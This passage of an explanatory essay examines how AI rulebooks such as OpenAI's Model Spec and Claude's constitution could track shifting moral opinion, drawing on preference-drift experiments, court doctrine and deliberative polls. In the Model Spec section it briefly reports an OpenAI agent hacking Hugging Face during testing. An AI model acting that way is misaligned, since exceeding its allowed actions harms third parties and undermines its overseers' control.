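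The limit assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per time step, so *n* grows only as the record gets longer. If opinion keeps drifting at a steady rate, *B* grows as fast as *n*, and the limit no longer shrinks. As in the earlier result for a window of verdicts, collecting for longer at the same rate can't remove the error from steady drift.

### How the researchers simulated the drift

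The first test used artificial data with eight weights, which shifted during the middle third of 100 time steps. Discounting got more than 80% of new comparisons right for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window did about as well in the end but was more sensitive to its length, and ordinary DPO did worst.

The other tests used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. To simulate drift, Son and colleagues took survey answers about global issues and gradually shifted the preferences from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Ordinary DPO predicted about 55% of the final preferences correctly, and the discounted version more than 60%. Guessing would get 50%. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend itself, didn't help meaningfully.

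To simulate sudden changes, the researchers had one automated judge label the older comparisons and another label the newer ones. In one dataset, the labels switched from favoring helpful answers to favoring safe ones. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, the discounted version was up to 20 points more accurate.

These tests show that discounting can work when there is a large change to follow, but nobody in them changed their mind. A difference between Americans and Germans isn't a change in American opinion over time, and automated judges don't vary from day to day as people do. The simulated changes were also very large. In one set of tests, discounting made little difference unless the two judges disagreed on more than 70% of the comparisons. The 31-point rise in Americans' acceptance of gay or lesbian relations is far smaller than that, even though it is one of the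 largest moral shifts in the polls. A typical set of hard cases would also include many questions on which opinion has barely moved. But an overall accuracy score could hide a few important cases where the majority has changed sides.

In the tests on helpfulness and safety, the researchers also set γ using a formula that included the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't usually know. For a change after step 80 of 100, the formula gives a γ of 0.77, which leaves the older data with about half a percent of the total weight.

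When preferences didn't change, discounting did no visible harm, although it effectively discards data. With γ at 0.95, an average over 100 rounds of comparisons is only about as precise as one over 39 equally weighted rounds. The researchers could tolerate this loss because they had 10,000 comparisons, but it might be a problem for a developer with 300 verdicts from people whose views are settled.

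### Models built from nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at changes over a much longer period. They worry that AI models trained on today's preferences could entrench today's moral mistakes, much as a model trained in an earlier century might have helped preserve slavery. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and continued training Meta's Llama 3 on each century's texts separately. This produced nine models, one for each century from the 13th to the 21st, each in two sizes.

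These century models stand in for the people of their time. Each one chooses between two responses to each moral question, and the researchers then train an AI assistant on its choices. To measure a model's values, they question it and condense its answers into 19 numbers covering matters such as fairness, loyalty, deception and worldview. The score is the cosine similarity between two such lists, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

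The framework has three tasks, called following, predicting and co-evolving. In the first, the assistant has to match each century as it arrives. In the second, it sees the same data but scores more for resembling later centuries. In the third, the assistant also influences a simulated public. The researchers train this public partly on the next century's answers and partly on the assistant's, then check how far it has moved toward later centuries' values.

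Qiu and colleagues compared assistants trained on the current century's preferences with assistants trained on an extrapolation of past preferences. They extrapolated separately for each pair of responses. Suppose the 18th-century model prefers the second response, which counts as −1, and the 19th-century model prefers the first, which counts as +1. A straight line through these points treats this single reversal as the start of a trend and gives +3 for the 20th century, so the assistant would train on three copies of the preference for the first response.

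For each method, the researchers used both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, which uses a separate scoring model. The first number in each table cell is for an assistant that builds on its previous version each century, and the second is for one that starts afresh. Some cells have one number because the researchers reported only one. The maximum score is 8 for following and 45 for each other task.

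| Method | Following, DPO | Following, RLHF | Predicting, DPO | Predicting, RLHF | Co-evolving, DPO | Co-evolving, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.03 / 6.91 | 3.58 / 4.28 | 31.7 / 31.3 | 23.3 / 16.8 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| Extrapolation, one century ahead | 6.95 / 6.78 | 0.58 / 6.24 | 31.3 / 31.0 | 5.1 / 27.2 | 36.5 | Failed |
| Extrapolation, two centuries ahead | 6.68 / 6.62 | 2.55 / 6.75 | 30.1 / 29.8 | 18.1 / 29.5 | 39.0 | Failed |

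An assistant that followed current preferences and made no predictions scored highest on the predicting task. Extrapolation helped some of the RLHF assistants, but they still scored below every DPO assistant on that task. This fits the earlier finding that extrapolating a trend gains little and risks overshooting.

Extrapolating two centuries ahead scored highest in the co-evolving task, but only 0.3 points above an assistant that followed current preferences with RLHF. A difference this small could easily come from variation between training runs. Some of the very low scores are also unrelated to morality, because repeated training can damage a model until it no longer follows instructions. The model then gets no credit for that round, or for the whole co-evolving task.

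A score of 7.03 out of 8 means an average similarity of 0.88. The century models already resembled one another closely on some groups of questions, especially basic moral foundations, so an assistant that never changed might also have scored well. The published comparison doesn't include such an assistant.

The paper's mathematics is also inconsistent. Read literally, its formula for the one-century extrapolation just repeats the latest preferences, while the theorem about the same method describes a straight line, so it isn't clear exactly which methods the table compares. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive, and they ran the experiments only on the smaller models, with eight billion parameters.

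The co-evolving task is still useful because it drops the assumption that the AI doesn't affect people's verdicts. But the researchers chose how strongly the assistant influenced the simulated public, so the scores don't measure how strongly real assistants influence real people.

### Whether old texts can stand in for verdicts

Old texts differ from a panel's verdicts because they come only from people who could write, cover subjects those people chose, and survive only in part. Nobody in the 13th century answered the questions that researchers ask the model trained on that century's texts.

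The mix of texts could also affect the results. By Qiu and colleagues' figures for each source, about two thirds of their text comes from a collection of legal and administrative documents, and they acknowledge that the mix may differ between centuries. If one century's texts are mostly sermons and another's mostly court records, their models could give different moral answers even if the public's views were the same, and this virtual drift would look like real drift.

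The models also started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and another modern language model had cleaned up the old documents and translated archaic English. Underwood (2025) tentatively concludes in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that reliably simulating historical perspectives may require a model trained on period prose from the beginning. Qiu and colleagues report that their century models seem to have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and they later trained a second set to try to improve this.

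*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers taken from texts of the time. One type of question asks for a passage that would suit a particular writer, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930, gave the highest probability to a genuine answer on 24.9% of these questions. The figure was 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on web text, and 14.9% for a smaller modern model with extra fine-tuning. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text did worse than commercial ones, and no model's answers were fully persuasive.

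A model trained only on old text may reproduce the conventions of a genre more than the views of a population. One of the models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) learned only from Polish text printed before 1918. Given the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with the stock antisemitic figure of the period's newspapers. A larger model from the same project continued a neutral news opening with a birth notice. These are single samples, but they show how hard it would be to infer from the models' output what most Poles thought.

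Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, state that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of its period believed. They instead used Talkie to study people living now, in a randomized experiment where 240 participants tried to predict how an AI model would judge morally contested situations. Compared with participants who predicted a current model's judgments, those who predicted Talkie's became less inclined to see the past as more moral than the present. A short session with an AI model can therefore shift people's beliefs about morality, at least temporarily. However, the experiment measured beliefs about the past, and a change in those may not change how people judge particular cases.

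### Tracking with preferences and with written rules

To test whether a model tracks people's views, a researcher needs to know what those views are at each point in time. Son and colleagues knew the views exactly because they had created the changes, but their data did not follow any real person over time. Keswani and colleagues studied real people but could compare their models only with those people's later answers, which are themselves noisy. In ProgressGym, the target is another AI model, and it is doubtful that this model resembles the public of any historical period.

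The experiments also differ in how closely they resemble a revision loop. The discounted version of DPO trains a model once, at the end of the record, and the kidney networks are trained once and not updated afterward. Neither design could show a rule swinging back and forth, since that takes repeated revisions. ProgressGym updates its assistants century by century, but in only nine steps, and in the following and predicting tasks the assistant's behavior doesn't affect the preferences it receives next. None of the experiments included complaints about an earlier version, which are the most likely cause of oscillation.

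All of these experiments adjusted the numbers inside a model to fit people's choices or simulated preferences, and none tested written rules. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, unlike the wording of a rule. However, a person can read a rule and object to it, which is hardly possible with millions of numbers.

A developer could still use discounting to choose between two wordings of a rule. Over the same 100 monthly rounds, for example, version 1 might agree with 60% of the verdicts in the first 80 rounds and 40% in the last 20, while version 2 agrees with 40% and then 60%. Version 1 wins by 56% to 44% if all rounds have equal weight, but version 2 wins by 53% to 47% if γ is 0.95. The developer would then need to check that an assistant given version 2 behaves as the panel wants.

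## How published AI rulebooks have been revised

None of the experiments on changing preferences used a written rule, so the best evidence on how real AI rulebooks change is their published history. That history is short, as Anthropic published Claude's first constitution only in May 2023 and OpenAI published the first Model Spec a year later.

### The Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec set out objectives, rules and default behaviors, and OpenAI asked the public to comment on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*. OpenAI put the February 2025 version in the public domain and said it would stop writing a blog post for every update, according to its post *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Since then, OpenAI has recorded changes mainly in release notes and a public change log.

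| Main updates | Time since the row above | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12, 2025 | 9 months after the first version | Five levels of authority for instructions, more weight on intellectual freedom | Policy, public input |
| September 12, 2025 | 7 months | Rules for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, a new top level of authority, rewording after a public survey | New capability, public input, clarification |
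| October 27, 2025 | 6 weeks | Guidance on users with delusions or mania, a rule on supporting users' ties to other people | Protection of users |
| December 18, 2025 | 7 weeks | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Protection of users |
| August 18, 2026 | 8 months | Clearer rules for teenagers and for questions with false premises, removal of outdated advice | Clarification, new capability |
| October 29, 2026 | 10 weeks | Reorganization around five values, new guidance on memory and human oversight, removal of most style rules | New capability, policy |

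The last column is a judgment call, because OpenAI's stated reasons are brief and often mixed. New capabilities are the easiest cause to identify. The September 2025 rules for agents followed the release of ChatGPT Agent, and the August 2026 update dropped advice that only older models had needed, such as a rule telling models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI explains that newer models learn to do this in training.

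Incidents are harder to identify as causes of revisions, because OpenAI doesn't name any in its release notes as the reason for a change. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the October 2026 revision followed growing scrutiny after one of the company's AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face during testing. The new text has a clause that fits the incident, which tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. OpenAI doesn't cite a new law as the reason for any of these updates either, although the drafters may well have considered laws on teenagers' use of chatbots.

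Sometimes a model's behavior changed before the rule did. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, with guidance from mental health experts. It added guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec 24 days later. OpenAI says much of the drafting is translating existing work on behavior and safety into simpler, more consistent language. The company usually aims to keep the text zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior. The drafters therefore follow the company's near-term plans at least as much as the public's judgments.

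OpenAI says most updates to its rulebook come from public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in its policies, and new capabilities or products. It does not list repeated surveys that would show whether people's moral judgments are changing.

Moral opinion has also had little time to change. If opinion on some question had moved by 2 percentage points a year since May 2024, it would have moved by about 5 points by October 2026, slightly less than the 5.7 points needed to detect a change between two Gallup polls. Unless opinion on AI moves much faster than opinion on marriage or marijuana, even a developer determined to follow it would have had almost nothing to act on. OpenAI has sometimes made two updates within two months, which shows that it can change its text quickly but is very little evidence of whether it would notice a slow change in what people want.

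### Clauses that moved one way and then the other

The clearest reversal concerns style. The September 2025 update expanded the guidance on the model's default personality, and the October 2026 update removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI's reason was that the right style depends on each user's language, culture and preferences, and that the user's comments are the evidence for these. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the update also removed instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't consider matters of style.

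A second case involves side effects, such as deleting a file while tidying a folder. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), nobody in a conversation can override a root-level rule, while a user can override a user-level default, but only by explicit instruction. The September 2025 update introduced a rule that models should minimize irreversible actions and disclose them. By August 2026 this was a root-level rule, and in October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to user level.

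The company's overall position on side effects may be slightly tighter than before, even though it lowered this rule only three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Counting only changes of level would make the revision look like a loosening, but it also added the root-level clause about treating side effects as real and guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. Mowshowitz consulted Claude Opus on the changes and reports its assessment that lowering the rule made no practical difference, because users could already authorize such actions. He was still sorry to see it lowered.

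Each case is a single change of direction, and there is no series of public verdicts to compare it with, so neither is evidence of oscillation. The red-line principles, which rule out uses such as building weapons of mass destruction, did not change in October 2026.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles, some of them adapted from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic published a much longer replacement 32 months later, on January 21, 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from training the model on a simple list. One reason was that Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026).

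Anthropic's revised constitution for Claude relies more on explanation and judgment, but it also adds firm limits, including one against helping to kill or disempower humanity. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) describes the earlier versions as softer guidelines and links the new limits to Claude's growing power. Under the classification used for the Model Spec, most of these changes are responses to new capabilities.

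The 32 months between Anthropic's publications overstate the time between revisions, however. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document had been part of the model's training. A version of the new text was therefore shaping Claude's behavior at least two months before Anthropic published the text, and perhaps for much longer. For OpenAI, publication dates can make the lag look too short, because the company publishes some rules before it has trained a model to follow them.

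### Asking the public about the rules

Each company has collected verdicts from about a thousand people and turned some of those verdicts into rules. Anthropic went first, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in 2023 on an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults, who voted on possible rules for a chatbot or proposed their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives totals of 1,127 proposed statements and 38,252 votes.

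The participants voted on statements using Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The researchers favored statements with support in every group over those popular with only one side, which kept the most divisive statements out. This is a reasonable way to write a constitution that few people will hate, but a minority's view is unlikely to be included. If the majority later adopts that view, a constitution written this way will be late to include it.

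Anthropic estimated that the public's constitution overlapped with its own by roughly half. It then trained one research model on each text. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. The exercise had a much smaller effect on Claude itself. Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 mentions one principle that came from it, on respect for disability rights.

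OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey covered 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States. Each person judged between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their rankings. Their disagreements with the Model Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that many participants shared and sorted the resulting proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. Staff adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. They weighed risks that participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as the possibility that a permissive rule might allow mass political manipulation. OpenAI also warned that proposals affecting higher levels of authority were less likely to succeed.

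The dates put limits on the delay between a participant's verdict and a new rule. The researchers built the prompts around the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI published the survey on August 27, and some of the resulting changes appeared on September 12. The delay was therefore between about two weeks and seven months. If opinion drifted by 2 points a year, even seven months would leave the rule only about a point behind. But the delay keeps growing if a developer never repeats the survey.

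### Whether anyone answered twice

OpenAI came close to repeating it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to find out why people preferred some answers to others. Participants rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

The criteria often conflicted. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the answer to point out patriarchal power. The researchers released one dataset that keeps all such conflicts and another that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Under the second dataset's criteria, an answer to the polygyny question should have a neutral tone and mention how the practice affects gender equality. Hitzig and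 colleagues warn that this dataset often reflects the dominant views among participants.

To check the criteria, the researchers had 685 returning participants and 297 new ones rank three answers to each prompt. One answer was the crowd's earlier favorite, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it. The returning participants saw only prompts they had rated before.

Only one of the three answers came from the first round, so no participant compared the same two answers twice. This is therefore not a retest, and nobody can count the reversals. If the researchers had also repeated one of the original pairs, which would have required one more ranking per person, the returning group could have supplied the first estimate of noise in verdicts on AI behavior.

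The results still suggest some noise in the verdicts. Scores based on the criteria correctly predicted an individual's preference between two answers a little over 60% of the time, but they matched the crowd's combined order on about 75% of pairs. Without a retest, there's no way to tell how much of that gap came from noise and how much from real differences between people.

Anthropic's accounts of its exercise don't describe a second round with the same people either. The revision histories show how often a developer changes a text, what reasons it gives, and sometimes how long one survey took to have an effect. Finding out whether the rules are keeping up also requires a record of people's moral judgments over the same years.

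### "Evolving standards of decency"

American law has both records for one kind of moral rule. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that its meaning must come from society's "evolving standards of decency". The Supreme Court looks for these standards mainly in state laws, and also in how often juries impose a punishment. It gives polls much less weight. The Court then adds its own judgment.

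In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), the Court allowed states to execute people with intellectual disabilities. Its opinion cited polls in which 73% of Texans, 71% of Floridians and 66% of Georgians opposed such executions. But only two states with the death penalty had banned them, and 14 others had no death penalty. The Court said public opposition might eventually lead to laws, which it could rely on. By the time of *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the number of states that did not allow these executions had risen from 16 to 30, and the Court banned them nationwide.

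The length of the lag depends on what we measure it from. Six states joined in 2000 and 2001, which brought the total to more than half, so the Court was only a year or two behind a majority of states. It was at least 13 years behind the majorities in the three polls. Most of that delay came from waiting for legislatures, which have other priorities besides updating the law on executions. The wait protected the Court from reacting to one bad poll, much as a high threshold for change would protect a developer.

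But the Court doesn't apply a fixed threshold. In 1989 it also allowed executions for crimes committed at age 16 or 17, and in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) it banned them. Only five states had changed their position between the two rulings, compared with 14 for intellectual disability. A developer would have struggled to predict the next ruling from the number of states.

### The charge of a one-way ratchet

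Critics object that the test moves only toward leniency. The majority in *Atkins* had stressed how consistently state laws were changing in one direction. Justice Antonin Scalia answered in dissent that almost every death-penalty state had allowed these executions until recently, so the laws could change in only one direction. He also pointed out that just 18 of the 38 death-penalty states, or 47%, had a ban. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), he had already warned against letting a temporary consensus on leniency set a permanent limit on punishment.

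A record of moving in one direction doesn't prove the charge, because opinion may have moved the same way. Gallup's record low for acceptance of the death penalty suggests some of it did. A better test is a case where the laws were becoming harsher. Between 1995 and 2008, six states made the rape of a child punishable by death. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Court struck these laws down by five votes to four, partly because 44 states had no such law.

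Six states out of 50 are a long way from a consensus, so the majority had a good argument. But Justice Samuel Alito argued in his dissent that *Coker v. Georgia* (1977), which banned the death penalty for the rape of an adult woman, had discouraged legislatures from trying to pass death penalty laws for child rape. If he was right, the Court was treating the effects of its own earlier rule as evidence of what the country wanted.

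The Court has moved toward allowing harsher punishment at least once. *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) struck down the death penalty as states were then applying it. Within four years, 35 states had passed new death-penalty laws, and the Court cited them when it upheld the penalty in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976). The states could respond because most of the justices in the *Furman* majority had objected to arbitrary sentencing rather than to the penalty itself. A flat ban leaves states much less room to respond, although Florida in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024 passed death-penalty laws for child rape despite the ban in *Kennedy*.

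An AI rulebook could develop a similar ratchet if its developer relies on complaints. The grieving man may well complain if the assistant tells him that his brother never forgave him, but if it keeps quiet, he will probably never learn that it withheld anything. Over many such cases, complaints would push the rule toward silence, even if most people would want to be told. A panel that sees the whole case, including the emails, can object to either outcome.

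## Which changes in moral verdicts a rule should follow

A panel that sees the whole case may still change its verdict, and the developer then has to decide which verdict the rule should fit. Keswani and colleagues list the obvious options: the earlier verdict, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. None of these is always right, as two examples show.

A panel member judges 40 cases about painful truths each week. In the first two weeks, she considers who else is affected and what the user has to decide, and she rates the eulogy case 6, which favors silence. In the third week, she is tired, asks only whether the fact is true, and rates the same case 2.

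The other example is a population that came to reject a practice it had accepted. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that 90% of the American doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues reported that 97% of doctors given the same questionnaire at a university hospital preferred to tell patients. The two groups worked at different hospitals, but that can't explain a reversal this large.

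| The rule fits | Tired panel member | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The latest verdict | 2, from a week when she hardly thought about it | Tell patients |
| The earliest verdict | 6, her careful view | Keep hiding the diagnosis |
| The average | 4.7, a rating she never gave | Tell about half of patients, a policy that few doctors wanted in either year |
| Neither | The rule stays put until someone learns why she changed | The same, while patients wait |

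A rule should follow the doctors' latest verdict but the panel member's earliest. Averaging verdicts works well when they vary randomly around one view, but not when the view itself has changed. Waiting to change the rule is safe only if the existing one is tolerable.

### Legitimate and arbitrary changes

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those from reflection, and to ignore those caused by fatigue, lapses of attention or other arbitrary factors. They say that giving recent choices more weight suits legitimate change, while training methods that tolerate noisy feedback suit arbitrary change. If someone is still forming a view, they suggest showing her more cases before fitting a model to her answers. If she has a settled but complicated view, a developer could follow it and point out where her answers conflict.

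Knowing why a verdict changed doesn't always settle whether the change is legitimate. Suppose a panel member's own brother dies between two surveys, and she now wants the assistant to keep quiet. She has learned what the night before a funeral is like, which is relevant, but her grief may also bias her judgment.

A developer could describe the change some months later to the person whose verdict changed and ask whether they stand by it. The tired panel member would probably disown her score of 2. The doctors of 1979 would have stood by their new policy. The bereaved woman might go either way, but she would decide for herself. This test fails for manipulation, though, because someone who has been successfully manipulated will also stand by the result. So it matters how the change came about as well as whether the person endorses it.

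### Deference to current opinion

The democratic case for following the latest verdicts is that the people who live with a rule now should decide what it is. AI companies are not elected, and their staff have no special authority to declare the public's latest view a mistake. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that when people disagree in good faith, even about rights, deciding by majority respects them as equals because it gives each person's view the same weight. A developer who sets aside current opinion gives some people's views, usually including the developer's own, more weight than others'.

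One objection to rules that follow current opinion is that the public may not have formed that opinion independently. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a "realist" school of political science, which holds that the will of the people is mostly an illusion, or a product of manipulation and party loyalty. If the realists are right, whoever shapes public opinion also shapes any rule that follows it. That could include the AI company, whose assistant talks to the same people the company surveys.

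Supporters of democratic input can answer that this is a reason to improve public debate, since experts and company staff have loyalties and blind spots too. They can also point out that elections, fixed terms and legislatures slow the effect of public opinion on policy, so a developer could likewise defer to the public without following every survey.

Deference also requires a decision about whose opinion counts. In 1950, well before Oken's survey, William Kelly and Stanley Friesen found that nearly nine in ten cancer patients preferred to know their diagnosis. A rule based on the doctors' verdicts would have been the opposite of one based on the patients', even if neither group's views had changed. AI assistants have users in many countries, and no existing electorate matches that group of users.

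The tired panel member is less of a problem for this position than she seems, because one person's lapse barely changes the average. If everyone tires toward the end of a session, showing each person the cases in a different random order at least keeps fatigue from distorting some cases more than others.

### Deference to considered judgments

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls's reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgments, which people make in conditions where their sense of justice is likely to work well. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. In a 1951 paper, he also required stability, meaning evidence that competent people judge similar cases the same way at other times and places.

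On this view, the developer should discard the tired panel member's rating of 2 but keep her two earlier ratings. But a developer could call a verdict ill-considered just because it is inconvenient. A fair filter would use only the conditions under which people judged, such as the time they spent on a case, and the developer would set it before seeing the answers.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a deeper problem for philosophers who use verdicts on cases as evidence for or against moral theories. If someone judges an act right one week and wrong the next, though neither the act nor its circumstances have changed, both verdicts can't be correct. Without an independent way to tell which is correct, that person has no grounds for trusting either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people, which many philosophers think should make both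 less confident. It is even harder to dismiss one side as less competent when both verdicts come from the same person.

The argument is convincing when someone has given two opposite answers, since either could be a slip from her settled view. A third answer would usually show which one was the slip. If slips explain the retest data, they occur in 7.6% of answers, so the third answer would match her settled view about 92% of the time. Instability therefore makes a single verdict weaker evidence of her view, but verdicts are still useful unless she has no view at all.

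Moral verdicts need to be more reliable when the stakes are higher, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge when they compare an airplane with a skateboard. A rule about the tone of condolences can be based on less reliable verdicts than a rule about who gets a kidney.

A stable judgment can still be wrong. The doctors of 1961 could have given the same answer every week, calmly and with nothing to gain. They could also have reached equilibrium if they believed their first duty was to protect hope and judged every case accordingly. Rawls later responded with a "wide" equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. People are then less likely to reach equilibrium only because they never heard an objection, but a developer would have to supply the objections, and surveys rarely include them.

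### Whether deliberated verdicts last

Deliberative polls expose participants to objections to their views. Organizers survey a roughly representative sample, send participants a briefing with arguments on each side, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. If people changed their answers because they found better reasons, we might expect many of the changes to last.

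Fishkin and colleagues tested this after America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas to deliberate for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 only answered the surveys. The researchers used 26 questions that sharply divided the parties to score policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months later, about two thirds of the deliberators' average shift had disappeared, and there was no clear lasting effect on their policy views compared with the control group.

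Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, report a similar pattern from Kaposvár in Hungary, where residents spent a weekend in 2008 discussing unemployment and the European Union. The researchers re-interviewed 90 of them about a year later, along with 96 people who had been interested but hadn't come. Average answers to half of the 20 questions changed significantly during the event, and answers to a quarter of the questions were significantly different a year later. After comparing the two groups, the researchers attributed only two lasting effects to the deliberation.

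A later America in One Room event, about elections, had more durable results. *America in One Room*, a summary by Helena, one of the event's organizers, covers more than 500 deliberators and a control group after three months. The table shows examples from all three events. The last column is the share of the immediate shift that remained at the follow-up.

| Event and question | Before | Just after | Follow-up | Share that lasted |
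|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas: overall policy score | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |
| Dallas: immigration score | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Dallas: economy score | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Kaposvár: benefits for everyone in need | 53% | 80% | 59% | 22% |
| Kaposvár: government must provide jobs for all | 38% | 17% | 43% | None |
| Kaposvár: share of tax to spend at EU level | 10% | 23% | 19% | 69% |
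| Elections: votes for released felons | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Elections: audits of random ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

The election results aren't directly comparable with the others because the follow-up came after three months, not ten or twelve. Helena also lists only policy changes that remained significant, so we can't tell from its summary how often changes fade. The results are still good evidence that some changes last at least a few months. Perhaps views on ballot audits were more likely to last because people rarely hear about audits afterward, while immigration was in the news throughout the 2020 campaign.

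Hall, Wilson and Newman (2011), in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll*, followed people who had attended a one-day event on energy in Idaho. Average support changed significantly for only one of the five energy options, nuclear power, where it fell. Yet up to about 30% of participants changed their preferences substantially, both by the end of the day and again over the following months. The researchers conclude that the event didn't produce very durable attitudes, although they reached only 44 of the 61 participants eight months later.

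Fishkin and colleagues don't think reversion undermines a deliberated verdict. The event is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh and to produce a recommendation. Afterward people forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news. This defense is reasonable, since a jury's verdict still stands if the jurors can't remember the evidence a year later.

But people may instead have moved toward their group because the weekend was friendly or agreement was pleasant, and moved back when they got home. To help separate this explanation from forgetting, researchers could send half of the participants the original arguments after a year, without another meeting, and then ask everyone again. If only the people who reread the arguments returned to the views they held after deliberating, forgetting would probably explain most of the reversion. If neither group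 did, the social setting would become the more likely cause.

A revision loop should at least never compare a verdict people reached after deliberation with one from an ordinary poll. If a developer had used the Kaposvár result of 80% as the first survey and an ordinary poll a year later as the second, support for universal benefits would have seemed to fall by 21 points, even though it was six points higher than before the event. To measure how considered opinion changes, a developer would have to hold a similar event each time, preferably with new people.

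### Deference to better-informed opinion

A deliberative poll is also a modest attempt to discover what the public would think if it knew more. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), 962 Americans discussed climate and energy online and changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions. The usual interpretation is that such results show what the whole public would think under similarly good conditions. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that most people never took part, and many of them will disagree with the result. A rule based on it would bind people to views they don't hold, on the ground that they would hold them if they had taken part.

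Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, someone who wants a diamond picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense she wants box B, and an assistant that knew where the diamond was would help her best by giving her that box.

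Moral disagreements are rarely that simple, so Yudkowsky added safeguards. The AI would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. It would also have to consider how uncertain the extrapolation is, how much it contradicts itself, and how hard the result would be to explain to the person as she is now. He wanted a higher standard for imposing something people can't yet understand than for stopping something they would regret.

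Unlike the other positions so far, this one gives a clear reason to criticize the doctors' rule in 1961. If the doctors had known that most patients wanted the truth, and that hearing it did less harm than doctors feared, more of them might have told their patients. The tired panel member is also an easy case for this position, because the rule should follow the verdict she would have given if rested.

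The main weakness is that nobody can check the answer. A developer who claims to know what the public would think may just be describing their own views. The answer may also depend on the order in which people learn the facts. Someone who reads about deceived patients before reading about patients who lost hope could reach a different conclusion from someone who reads about them in the opposite order. The philosopher Connie Rosati adds that a fully informed version of a person might be so different from her that its preferences would have no authority over her.

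These objections are weaker when the extrapolation is short. Correcting a panel member's mistaken belief that the man asked whether his brother forgave him is hardly controversial, but a prediction of how she would vote after years of studying moral philosophy is much easier to dispute. A developer can also use predictions to find arguments the panel hasn't heard, put them to the panel, and count only the verdicts people then give, so a prediction would affect the rule only if it turned out to be right.

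### Rules that opinion can't change

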